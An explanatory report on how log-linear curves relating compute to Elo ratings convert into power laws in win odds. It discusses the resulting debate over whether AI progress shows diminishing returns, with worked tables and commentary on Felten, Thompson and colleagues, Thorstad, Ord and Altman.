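# What Log-Linear Compute-to-Skill Curves Imply About the Cost of a Competitive Edge

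## How compute, Elo ratings and win odds are related

Game-playing programs get stronger when they have more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running them. In several games, over a wide range of compute, each doubling adds about the same number of points to the program's Elo rating, the scale that chess federations use to rank players. This relation is called log-linear because the rating forms a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists Hex, Connect Four and Pentago as games where experimenters have found this pattern, and it also cites the historical record of chess and Go programs.

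Each doubling of compute adds the same number of Elo points, although the second doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the first and the tenth takes 512 times as much. Measured in points, the return on each added unit of compute therefore falls. But the difference between two Elo ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning, so each doubling multiplies the odds against a given opponent by the same factor, and the odds soon grow large with repeated doublings.

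People have also used these curves as evidence about AI in general, usually with chess as the example. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), put the historical growth in chess programs' ratings at about 50 points a year. The previous post in the series showed that ratings had risen linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. CITP took this to mean that exponential inputs had produced only linear improvement. Whether that follows depends on what a rating point measures.

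### Compute, ratings and expected scores

Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic operations a processor carries out. Training compute is used to make a program, and inference compute is used to run it, for instance to search ahead before each move. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied training compute using AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns by playing against itself. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of training steps, the number of simulations per move, the compute needed for one pass through the network, and the number of new positions the program generates between steps.

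Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero programs on Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the inference compute. A figure for "points per doubling" therefore means little unless we know which kind of compute is doubling. The algebra below works for either kind, as long as the slope and the compute ratio refer to the same one.

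The rating scale comes from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, whose system the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game. For player A against player B, Elo's formula gives

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%.

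Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula. Add 500 points to every player and no prediction changes, so the zero of the scale is a convention. Jones, for example, set perfect play at zero, which gives every weaker program a negative rating. The number 400 is a convention too. According to Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, Elo picked the scale so that a 200-point lead would come out near an easily remembered 75%. (The exact lead for 75% is 190.85 points.)

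Win odds are the expected score divided by one minus the expected score. Write D for A's lead in rating points. A's expected score is then 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), and B's share, which is what remains, is 10^(−D/400)/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Divide the first by the second, and the denominators cancel:

odds = 10^(D/400)

A 400-point Elo lead means win odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. Odds of 2 to 1 require a lead of 120.4 points, which is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 2.

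In a game without draws, such as Hex, the odds are the number of wins per loss. In chess, a draw counts as half a point, so different records can give the same odds. An expected score of 91%, which gives odds of about 10 to 1, could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses.

### Strength as lottery tickets

Elo's formula uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, each player has a strength, which is a positive number, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

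Fogelson and colleagues compare this to a lottery, an image they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and one random draw decides the game. If A holds three tickets and the opponent holds one, A has a three in four chance of winning, so the odds are 3 to 1, the same as the ratio of their tickets. Giving everyone ten times as many tickets would not change the odds. Ord uses the same image, with tickets of two colours in a hat, in a reply to the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*.

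An Elo rating is the logarithm of the ticket count, stretched by a factor of 400:

rating = 400 × log10(strength)

Wise illustrates the logarithm with four players ranked so that each beats the one below 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. Their strengths are 1, 3, 9 and 27, while their ratings rise in equal steps of about 191 points. The odds multiply with each step, so the fourth player beats the first at 27 to 1, or 96% of the time.

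The model assumes this multiplication, but it does not hold in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock and loses to one who always chooses scissors. No ticket counts can reproduce that, and Jones notes that Elo ratings are uninformative there. Draws are a smaller problem. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for them, as Wise observes, so in practice people count a draw as half a win and treat the formula's output as the expected score.

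The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that strength has a true zero, at which a player loses to everyone, and that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. Ratings have no true zero, so doubling one is not meaningful. The two scales still make identical predictions, as Princeton CITP showed with an exponentiated rating called "ExpElo", and people dispute which is the natural measure of skill.

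### From points per doubling to odds

Now suppose that each doubling of compute adds k Elo points. Let r be the ratio of A's compute to B's. The number of doublings between them is log2(r), so A leads by

D = k × log2(r)

Each doubling multiplies A's odds by 10^(k/400). Since 2 equals 10^0.301, this factor is the same as 2^(k/120.4). Apply it log2(r) times, and the 2 and its logarithm cancel, leaving

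odds = r^α, where α = k/120.4

In the lottery picture, a player's number of tickets grows as compute raised to the power α, the compute exponent. This relation is a power law, so multiplying compute by a constant always multiplies the number of tickets by a constant. Neumann and Gros reach the same result from the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute. If that gain is c points, then α = c/400. They add that researchers had sometimes overlooked scaling laws of this kind because a power law in strength looks like a log-linear relation when results are given in Elo.

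The formula applies only if both players are on the same curve. Neumann and Gros fitted their curve to the programs rated at least as high as every other program trained with the same compute or less. A program with a badly sized network or worse algorithms falls below that curve, so its owner can have twice a rival's compute without getting the full k-point advantage.

If k = 70, for example, α is about 0.58. In the table, A and B start at parity, then A's compute doubles repeatedly while B's stays fixed. All entries are this report's own calculations from the formula, using a slope chosen for illustration.

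| A's compute, as a multiple of B's | Elo lead | Win odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 140 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 8 | 210 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 16 | 280 | 5.0 to 1 | 83% |
| 32 | 350 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |

The last three columns describe the same six matches. The Elo lead rises by 70 points in each row because the curve is log-linear. The odds rise by half in each row, so their gain grows from 0.5 in the first step to 2.5 in the last. The expected score rises by about 10 percentage points, then 9, 8, 6 and 5. After ten doublings, the odds are 56 to 1 and the expected score is 98.3%. An eleventh doubling again raises the odds by half but adds only 0.6 of a percentage point to the expected score.

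Successive doublings of compute add less and less to a player's expected score only once that player is ahead. A program with a thirty-second of its opponent's compute has an expected score of 12%, and successive doublings raise it to 17, 23, 31, 40 and 50%, each step larger than the one before. A doubling adds the most to the expected score when the two sides are close to even.

The flattening is also little evidence of a limit on strength, because the expected score cannot exceed 100% however many tickets a player holds. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about games without draws, where strength against a fixed opponent could in principle grow without limit as the win rate approaches 100%. In real games the growth can end earlier, because once a program plays perfectly, more compute cannot improve it and its Elo stops rising.

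### The price of an edge

Often the useful question runs the other way. Given the odds a player wants, how much compute does it take? Solving the power law for r gives the price of an edge, as a multiple of the opponent's compute:

compute ratio = odds^(1/α)

At 70 Elo points per doubling of compute, 10 to 1 odds require about 52 times the opponent's compute. Odds of 100 to 1 require about 2,760 times, the square of the first figure before rounding, because a player who already has 10 to 1 odds must multiply its compute by about 52 again to reach 100 to 1.

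Smaller edges take much less compute. Wise recalls that during AlphaGo's training, a new version had to score 55% over 400 games against the previous best to replace it. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. Doubling compute adds 70 points on this curve, so a 35-point lead requires 1.4 times the opponent's compute.

The compute needed for an edge depends heavily on the slope. The next table, again calculated for this report from the formula, gives the compute multiple for two sizes of edge at five slopes.

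| Elo points per doubling (k) | Compute exponent (α) | Price of 2 to 1 odds | Price of 10 to 1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.25 | 1.7 times | about 6 times |
| 120 | 1.00 | 2 times | about 10 times |
| 70 | 0.58 | 3.3 times | about 52 times |
| 30 | 0.25 | 16 times | about 10,000 times |
| 14 | 0.12 | 390 times | about 400 million times |

All five rows are log-linear curves, and each would plot as a straight line. Yet a well-funded player might readily use 6 times a rival's compute, while nobody is going to use 400 million times as much. The multiples differ so widely because the slope k is in the exponent, so halving k squares the required multiple. Fairly small errors in measuring k also matter. If the true slope is 80 rather than 70, the compute needed for 10 to 1 odds falls from 52 to 32 times the opponent's, and if it is 60, the multiple rises to about 100.

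The compute needed for given odds is a multiple of the opponent's compute, so the absolute amount grows with whatever the opponent has used. At k = 70, 10 to 1 odds take 52 units against an opponent who used 1 unit, and 52,000 against one who used 1,000. The formula treats the opponent's compute as fixed, so it doesn't account for the opponent adding more in response.

### The threshold at 120 points per doubling

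In the table row for 120.4 Elo points per doubling of compute, α equals 1, so the odds of winning equal the compute ratio. In the lottery picture, each unit of compute is one ticket, so a side with twice the compute has 2 to 1 odds and a side with ten times the compute has 10 to 1 odds.

Jones describes a toy model, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that behaves in exactly this way. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. Each number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of all the draws. A player with twice the opponent's compute therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones had noticed that a Hex program with double its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of its games. He suggested that each program might in effect have a pool of strategies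 proportional to its compute, with the better pick winning, but given his evidence he was willing to call the match only "serendipity".

When α is below 1, the odds of winning grow less than proportionally with compute. At 70 points per doubling, a hundredfold advantage in compute yields odds of only about 15 to 1. Each further unit of compute adds less than the one before it, whether the gain is measured in Elo, odds or expected score.

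Above the threshold, each further unit of compute adds more to the win odds than the last one did. At 150 Elo points per doubling, for example, a hundredfold compute advantage yields odds of about 310 to 1. The Elo gain per unit still shrinks, as it does on any log-linear curve, and so does the gain in expected score for a player who is ahead. Whether returns are diminishing in the same set of matches therefore depends on which measure is used.

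In real games, the exponent can be below or above 1. Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, and calculated one of roughly 1.3 from Jones's Hex results.

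## The case that the curve shows diminishing returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote the CITP posts on chess ratings in January 2018 as part of an argument about the future of AI. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted that a machine more intelligent than any person would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Felten doubted that the explosion was certain. He wanted an example of how much an AI system improves as its inputs grow, and chess had more than 30 years of records.

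Over that period computing power grew by about 60% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months, and chess algorithms improved at a similar exponential rate. Felten's claim that these inputs had produced only linear improvement depended on treating Elo as "the natural measure of chess-playing skill". His figure of 50 points a year works out to about 74 points per doubling of computing power, or about 37 if better algorithms also count as an input.

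Felten thought medicine followed a similar pattern. Researchers can use each doubling of computing power to find drugs and evaluate treatments, but people's health improves far more slowly than computers do. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, even rapidly improving machines would make slow progress at designing their successors. He also sketched a growth equation in which no explosion occurs.

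### Elo or its exponential

Some readers replied that a straight line in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In his next Princeton CITP post, Felten accepted that the line becomes an exponential curve on ExpElo, an exponentiated version of Elo that makes the same predictions. He added that anyone can exponentiate a measure that grows linearly, or take the logarithm of one that grows exponentially. The shape of a graph therefore can't settle the dispute.

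Felten therefore looked to chess practice to decide which scale best captures what people mean by intelligence at chess. Chess officials had adopted Elo's system long before the debate about AI progress, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on), each 200 Elo points wide. Since chess players already ranked humans by Elo, Felten saw no reason to switch scales for machines.

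The Elo convention is old, and nobody picked it to make AI progress look slow, which counts in its favour. But the even spacing of the classes is weak evidence, because the classes are just as regular on the ExpElo scale. A 200-point gap means odds of about 3.2 to 1 wherever it falls, so a federation that published ExpElo ratings could keep the same classes and write their boundaries as 1, 3.2, 10, 32 and so on. Seismologists also report earthquakes in evenly spaced magnitudes, although each whole step means ten times the ground motion, and nobody takes equal steps in magnitude to mean equal increases in damage.

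The value of a rating gap depends on something outside the rating, such as the prize money a stronger player wins or the years of study it takes to reach the higher rating. The class system records neither, and it covers only human players. The highest human rating on record is 2882, while the best program on Felten's graph was rated around 3400.

A reader, Sami Liedes, argued in the comments that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary and its growth rate means nothing. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but replied that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong. Another reader objected that error rates cannot fall below zero and that the last cases left are the hard ones. He asked whether a student who scores 75% on a maths test is 50% smarter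 than one who scores 50%.

If Felten's reply to Liedes is right, the chess graph alone is not enough to support his argument. The argument also needs evidence from tasks whose output people measure in units that mean something outside a contest.

### Five fields, measured against computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, provide three examples of such tasks. They collected historical records of performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, then fitted a straight line to performance against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain in performance that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power.

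| Field | Measure of computing power | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Floating-point operations per second | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Capacity of the US weather agency's computers | Average error in forecast temperature | 0.30 to 0.36°F less error | 73 to 94% | 18 to 22 |
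| Protein folding | Processors × speed × running time | Similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | Speed of BP's computers | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against humans, and later ones come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. For Go, the researchers inferred each program's human rank from its opponents and the handicap stones it gave or received, then converted that rank to Elo with the European Go Federation's table. The slope is about 73 Elo points per doubling of computing power for chess and about 74 for Go. A player on the chess line would need roughly 45 times an opponent's computing power for 10 to 1 odds.

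One reason for such a curve in chess is that programs look ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with each further move. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, with ten possible moves each time, looking four moves ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. A hundred times the computing power therefore lets the program look only two moves further ahead. Similarly, weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, so doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

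Thompson and colleagues summarise the fifth column of the table by saying that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in these fields. This figure is R², which measures how closely the data points follow the fitted line. It does not separate the effect of computing power from that of everything else that improved over the same decades, including algorithms, so the slope includes some of the gains from better algorithms. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

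Thompson and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing changes in performance with changes in computing power from one observation to the next. This reduces the risk of linking two trends just because both are rising. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power stayed high, at 209 points. In chess, it fell to 93 points with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the changes in rating. In weather prediction, the effect remained statistically significant only for the three-day forecast. The test can miss a real effect because designers may need years to make full use of new hardware. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments within each field, such as forecasters letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves.

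The protein and oil results are less secure than their high percentages suggest. The researchers reviewed about 200 protein-folding papers and found usable figures on computation for five systems. For oil, they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because they did not trust its figures. They also had to correct for the easy wells running out, which they estimated had lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power. BP's computing power rose steadily over the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

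### Logarithms on the output side

Economists usually model production with power laws, in which output depends on capital, labour and other inputs, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of an input then adds less than the last. But when an input grows exponentially, output also grows exponentially, though more slowly. Thompson and colleagues say the five fields they studied behave differently, because exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

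For chess and Go, this contrast comes from the choice of scale, because a log-linear curve in Elo is a power law in win odds. The compute exponent is about 0.6 in both games, higher than the 0.25 to 0.4 that Thompson and colleagues quote for the effect of physical capital on national output. Because the exponent is still below 1, returns on these two slopes diminish in odds as well as in Elo points, though far more gently in odds.

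Their own comparison with physical capital gives a very different number because they fitted power laws to the ratings themselves. The exponents ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 across the five fields, with 0.05 for chess and Go. For the games, they took the logarithm of Elo, which is already a logarithmic scale, so the exponent depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. At a rating of 2000, the chess slope corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05. If the federation added 1000 points to everyone's rating, the exponent would drop to about 0.035.

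The objection about odds doesn't apply to the other three fields, because degrees of forecast error, percentage points of drilling success and the protein similarity score are not logarithms. Weather is the best example of the three. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, so reducing it by one more degree requires about a thousand times the computing power. People plan harvests and power supplies around these temperatures as they are, so there is no reason to exponentiate them.

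Even for weather forecasts, the evidence for a logarithmic curve over a power law is thin. Under a power law with the small exponent that Thompson and colleagues estimate for three-day forecasts, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 8%. Starting from an error of 5°F, three such increases would cut it by 0.39, 0.36 and 0.33 degrees, which is hard to distinguish from a steady third of a degree each time. The two curves also fit the weather data about equally well. Both imply steeply diminishing returns in degrees, so the sceptical reading of the weather record holds either way.

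### Thorstad's challenge

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses these results to argue against the claim that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than processing speed or memory. If it grew in proportion to them, continued exponential growth in hardware would be enough for exponential growth in intelligence. He cites Thompson and colleagues for the pattern that exponential growth in computing capacity has led, at best, to linear growth in performance.

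If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would take faster-than-exponential growth in computing. Suppose that a system's intelligence is the number of times its designers have doubled its compute. Each doubling of intelligence then requires squaring the compute. Going from 10 to 20 raises the compute from about a thousand units to a million, and going from 20 to 40 raises it to a trillion.

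Critics might say that chess ratings and weather forecasts are poor proxies for intelligence. Thorstad invites them to name a better measure that consistently grows exponentially, and writes that "no plausible metrics have been provided". He also warns against treating intelligence as proportional to hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so by that measure computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Anyone who accepts this must explain what "intelligent" means here, and why that kind of intelligence would make a machine better at designing other machines.

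ExpElo meets the first part of the challenge, since a chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year doubles its count of lottery tickets about every 2.4 years. It does not meet the second part, because exponentiating a rating adds no information about what the program can do. The time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a set success rate, has grown exponentially and is a more promising candidate.

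But Thorstad's use of Elo also has a weakness. He explains that writers on growth usually mean relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 units is the same as going from 2 to 4. Relative growth makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which Elo lacks. The claim he is attacking, that machines will be "orders of magnitude" more intelligent, therefore cannot be stated in Elo points. It can be stated in terms of strength, which has grown exponentially in the chess record. So his argument from games depends on Felten's claim that Elo is the natural measure, although his argument from weather forecasts does not.

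### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord extended the sceptical reading to language models in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, which plots the model's accuracy on difficult high-school mathematics problems against compute. The points lie close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by a constant factor. Computer scientists usually take such exponential growth as a sign that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable.

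Ord's other example is the relation that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 between training compute and a language model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss follows a power law, falling as the 1/20th power of compute, so halving it takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that researchers had halved the loss once, and that halving it again would take a further million times the compute. He calls this 20th-power growth in compute better than exponential growth but still very poor, since computer scientists rarely meet powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

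Loss, like Elo, is already a logarithm. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. In Ord's example, the loss halves from 6 to 3, which in the usual units means that this typical probability rises about twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%. That took a million times the compute, so the probability grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.22. Ord's conclusion is therefore weaker after exponentiating, but it still holds.

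The same conversion changes the o1 chart more. A fixed set of test questions resembles a fixed opponent. If the odds of answering correctly rise as a power of compute, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-curve whose middle section looks straight. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) notes that when researchers ran models many times on each problem and kept the best answer, the results also formed an S-curve that looked roughly linear between about 20% and 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by 16. As in chess, whether that counts as slow progress depends on whether percentage points or odds are the right unit.

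Ord's point about algorithms does not depend on the unit. He cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, such a gain moves the line left without making it steeper. A chess program that gains 70 Elo points per doubling of compute would gain about 111 points from a threefold improvement in efficiency, and would still gain 70 from its next doubling.

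For contrast, Ord points to alpha-beta pruning, a technique that lets game programs skip moves that cannot affect their choice. It halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead, which doubles the slope of the line. An increase from 70 to 140 points would reduce the compute needed for 10 to 1 odds from 52 times the opponent's to about 7 times.

### What the sceptical case needs

The modest version of the sceptical case is that each added unit of compute helps less than the one before. This is true in chess and Go if the compute exponent is below 1, and the slopes in Thompson and colleagues' data meet that condition. The stronger version is that exponential growth in compute brings only linear growth in intelligence. This is true only if equal steps on the chosen scale matter equally, so that the hundredth Elo point or percentage point matters no more than the first.

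Ord allows in the Forethought essay that financial returns might rise very quickly with technical measures of quality, and could even outpace the growth in resources. Ben West argued this point in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, citing an OpenAI blog post in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. If value grows exponentially too, exponential costs may be worth paying. Ord doubted that the extra compute had caused the extra revenue, because that would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute despite changes in customers, prices and training methods. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute.

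The sceptics' case also depends on compute becoming expensive. For decades its price fell as the amount used grew. The cost of the computers behind leading chess programs peaked around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell while ratings kept rising. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields as Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, breaks down and exponential growth in computing starts to require exponential growth in spending. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, Ord similarly expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, though he allowed that new ways of using compute might take over when the current ones run out.

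The case also requires that the lines on these charts measure returns to compute on a given task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a system may use more compute simply because it is doing longer tasks, just as a person may take twice as long over a job twice the size without facing diminishing returns. In the discussion of that post, Ord agreed that the data contain a range where this happens, and said that it looks even better than the post suggested. For some models, the length of task they could complete at first grew as the fifth power of compute or faster, before the curve flattened.

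Finally, the pattern has to carry over from playing games and forecasting weather to building AI systems. Felten treated this as an open question in computational complexity, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He found it "very plausible" that machine design has the same diminishing returns as chess and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He offered no measurements of machine design, and none of the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied involves designing AI.

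## The case that win odds grow too fast to call this diminishing

Someone who plays to win has reason to measure progress in odds, and by that measure "diminishing returns" seems a poor description of Felten's chess record. At 50 Elo points a year, 30 years of linear improvement add up to 1,500 points. Under Elo's formula, that gain moves the odds against the starting program from even to about 5,600 to 1 in the later program's favor.

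### Odds multiply along a ladder of players

The figure of 5,600 to 1 follows from a chain of closer matches, not from games between the oldest program and the newest. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, the odds multiply, so A beats C at 100 to 1.

Extra strength that adds little to a player's expected score against a weak opponent adds a lot when a stronger opponent is available. A small gain against one opponent is therefore not a good objection to counting in odds. B has an expected score of 91% against C, and A has 99%, a difference of only 8 percentage points. But the same extra strength gives A an expected score of 91% against B.

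Multiplying odds can fail even in games without rock-paper-scissors cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a game with three players in a clear order. The first beats each of the others with the same probability, and the second beats the third with a different one. If those probabilities were 55% and 95%, for example, multiplying the first player's odds against the second by the second's odds against the third would give the first player odds of about 23 to 1 over the third, but the true odds are 1.2 to 1. Elo ratings fitted to these results would place the second player above the first, because the second scores more points overall.

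*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also cites research that found cycles among Go programs and in human chess games. The ladder may also have a top. Jones notes that the program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so no amount of compute gives better than even odds against it when the players take turns to move first. Odds of 10 to 1 between neighbours on the ladder are easy to check, but the 5,600 to 1 figure is an extrapolation, and checking it directly would take tens of thousands of games.

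### Odds against a fixed opponent over time

Suppose a company's compute grows fivefold every year and each doubling adds 70 Elo points. The compute exponent is then about 0.58, so each year adds 163 points and multiplies the win odds by 5^0.58, or about 2.5. The table uses the formula and assumes the opponent stays at the company's starting level.

| Year | Compute, as a multiple of the opponent's | Elo lead | Win odds | Expected score |
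|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 163 | 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 25 | 325 | 6.5 to 1 | 87% |
| 3 | 125 | 488 | 17 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 625 | 650 | 42 to 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 813 | 108 to 1 | 99% |

The odds pass 100 to 1 in the fifth year. Compute doubles about every five months here and the odds double about every nine, so both grow exponentially.

A steady rise in Elo can also look sudden to an opponent. A program with an expected score of 9% needs another 800 points to reach 91%, and at this pace it gains them in just under five years.

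Moving from an even match to an expected score of 99% takes only about 11.4 doublings of compute, or 2,700 times as much. Thorstad's transistor counts doubled 25 times between 1972 and 2022, more than twice as many doublings as this requires. On a steeper curve, with 150 points per doubling, the same gain takes only 5.3 doublings, or about 40 times the compute.

### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an economic version of this argument in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He first observes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly compute and data. His second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and his third is that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason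 for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

Altman thus accepts the logarithm that the sceptics emphasise, but relies on value growing fast enough to offset it. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies value by four, ten times the resources bring four times the value, so returns still diminish even though value grows exponentially with intelligence. Value grows as fast as resources only if each unit multiplies it by at least ten. "Super-exponential" means that this multiplier keeps rising, so it would eventually pass ten if the pattern lasted.

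The essay contains no data on the third observation. Altman also has a commercial interest in it, since OpenAI needs investors to keep paying for larger amounts of compute. This interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make him wrong.

One possible mechanism is that slightly more reliable systems can do much longer jobs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start with a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p and fails the whole task if it makes a single mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so it can complete ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but lengthens the task about tenfold, as much as going from 90% to 99%. For accurate models, the length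 is roughly proportional to the odds of getting a step right.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired common words with numbers. The models then received words from the list one at a time and had to keep a running total of their numbers. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but within each family, the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit did not seem to shrink with size, though the researchers had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

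The formula was too simple to describe how the models behaved. Many made more errors once their context contained their own earlier mistakes, so their accuracy fell as the task went on. Models that reason at length before answering avoided this problem, and one version of GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

These results measure task length, and the step from length to money is an assumption. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, and argue that longer tasks may therefore be worth more. But under hourly pay, value would grow in proportion to length, which supports exponential, but not super-exponential, growth in value on a scale like Elo.

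### Revenue per index point

Revenue offers a more direct test. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, used it as one of three ways to forecast when AI will replace human programmers at the leading AI companies. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many AI benchmarks. In its model, each tenfold increase in effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) adds a constant number of ECI points. Revenue is then a power law in effective compute, as win odds are in compute.

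The ratio describes real data, but it is weak evidence that smarter models caused the revenue growth. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project puts Anthropic's revenue growth at tenfold a year over several years. Two trends this steady will produce a constant ratio, here about tenfold per 15 points, even if neither causes the other. The number of data centres or of people who had heard of chatbots would have tracked revenue too. The figures would also fit Ord's suspicion that growing revenue pays for the compute.

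The ratio of index points to revenue growth also differs between companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. If OpenAI's models improved as fast as the index, a tenfold rise in its revenue would take nearly 30 points, twice the AI Futures Project's figure.

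The AI Futures Project names other causes that its ratio leaves out, such as the profit margin on running models and the share of compute that companies devote to customers. It also warns that revenue may not be an exponential function of ECI at all, and expects growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. (In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that AI had accelerated research more than their August model had predicted, and brought their forecasts forward. The past ratio of revenue to index points does not depend on that model.)

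Even if better models caused all of the growth, the figures would not clearly meet Altman's condition. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has recently grown around 15-fold a year. If revenue grows tenfold a year, its exponent relative to effective compute is about 0.85, which means diminishing returns. Relative to raw compute, which grows fivefold a year, the exponent is about 1.4, which means increasing returns. OpenAI's revenue has grown more slowly, so its exponents are about 0.4 and 0.7, which means diminishing returns on both measures. The result therefore depends on the company and on whether better algorithms count as a paid input.

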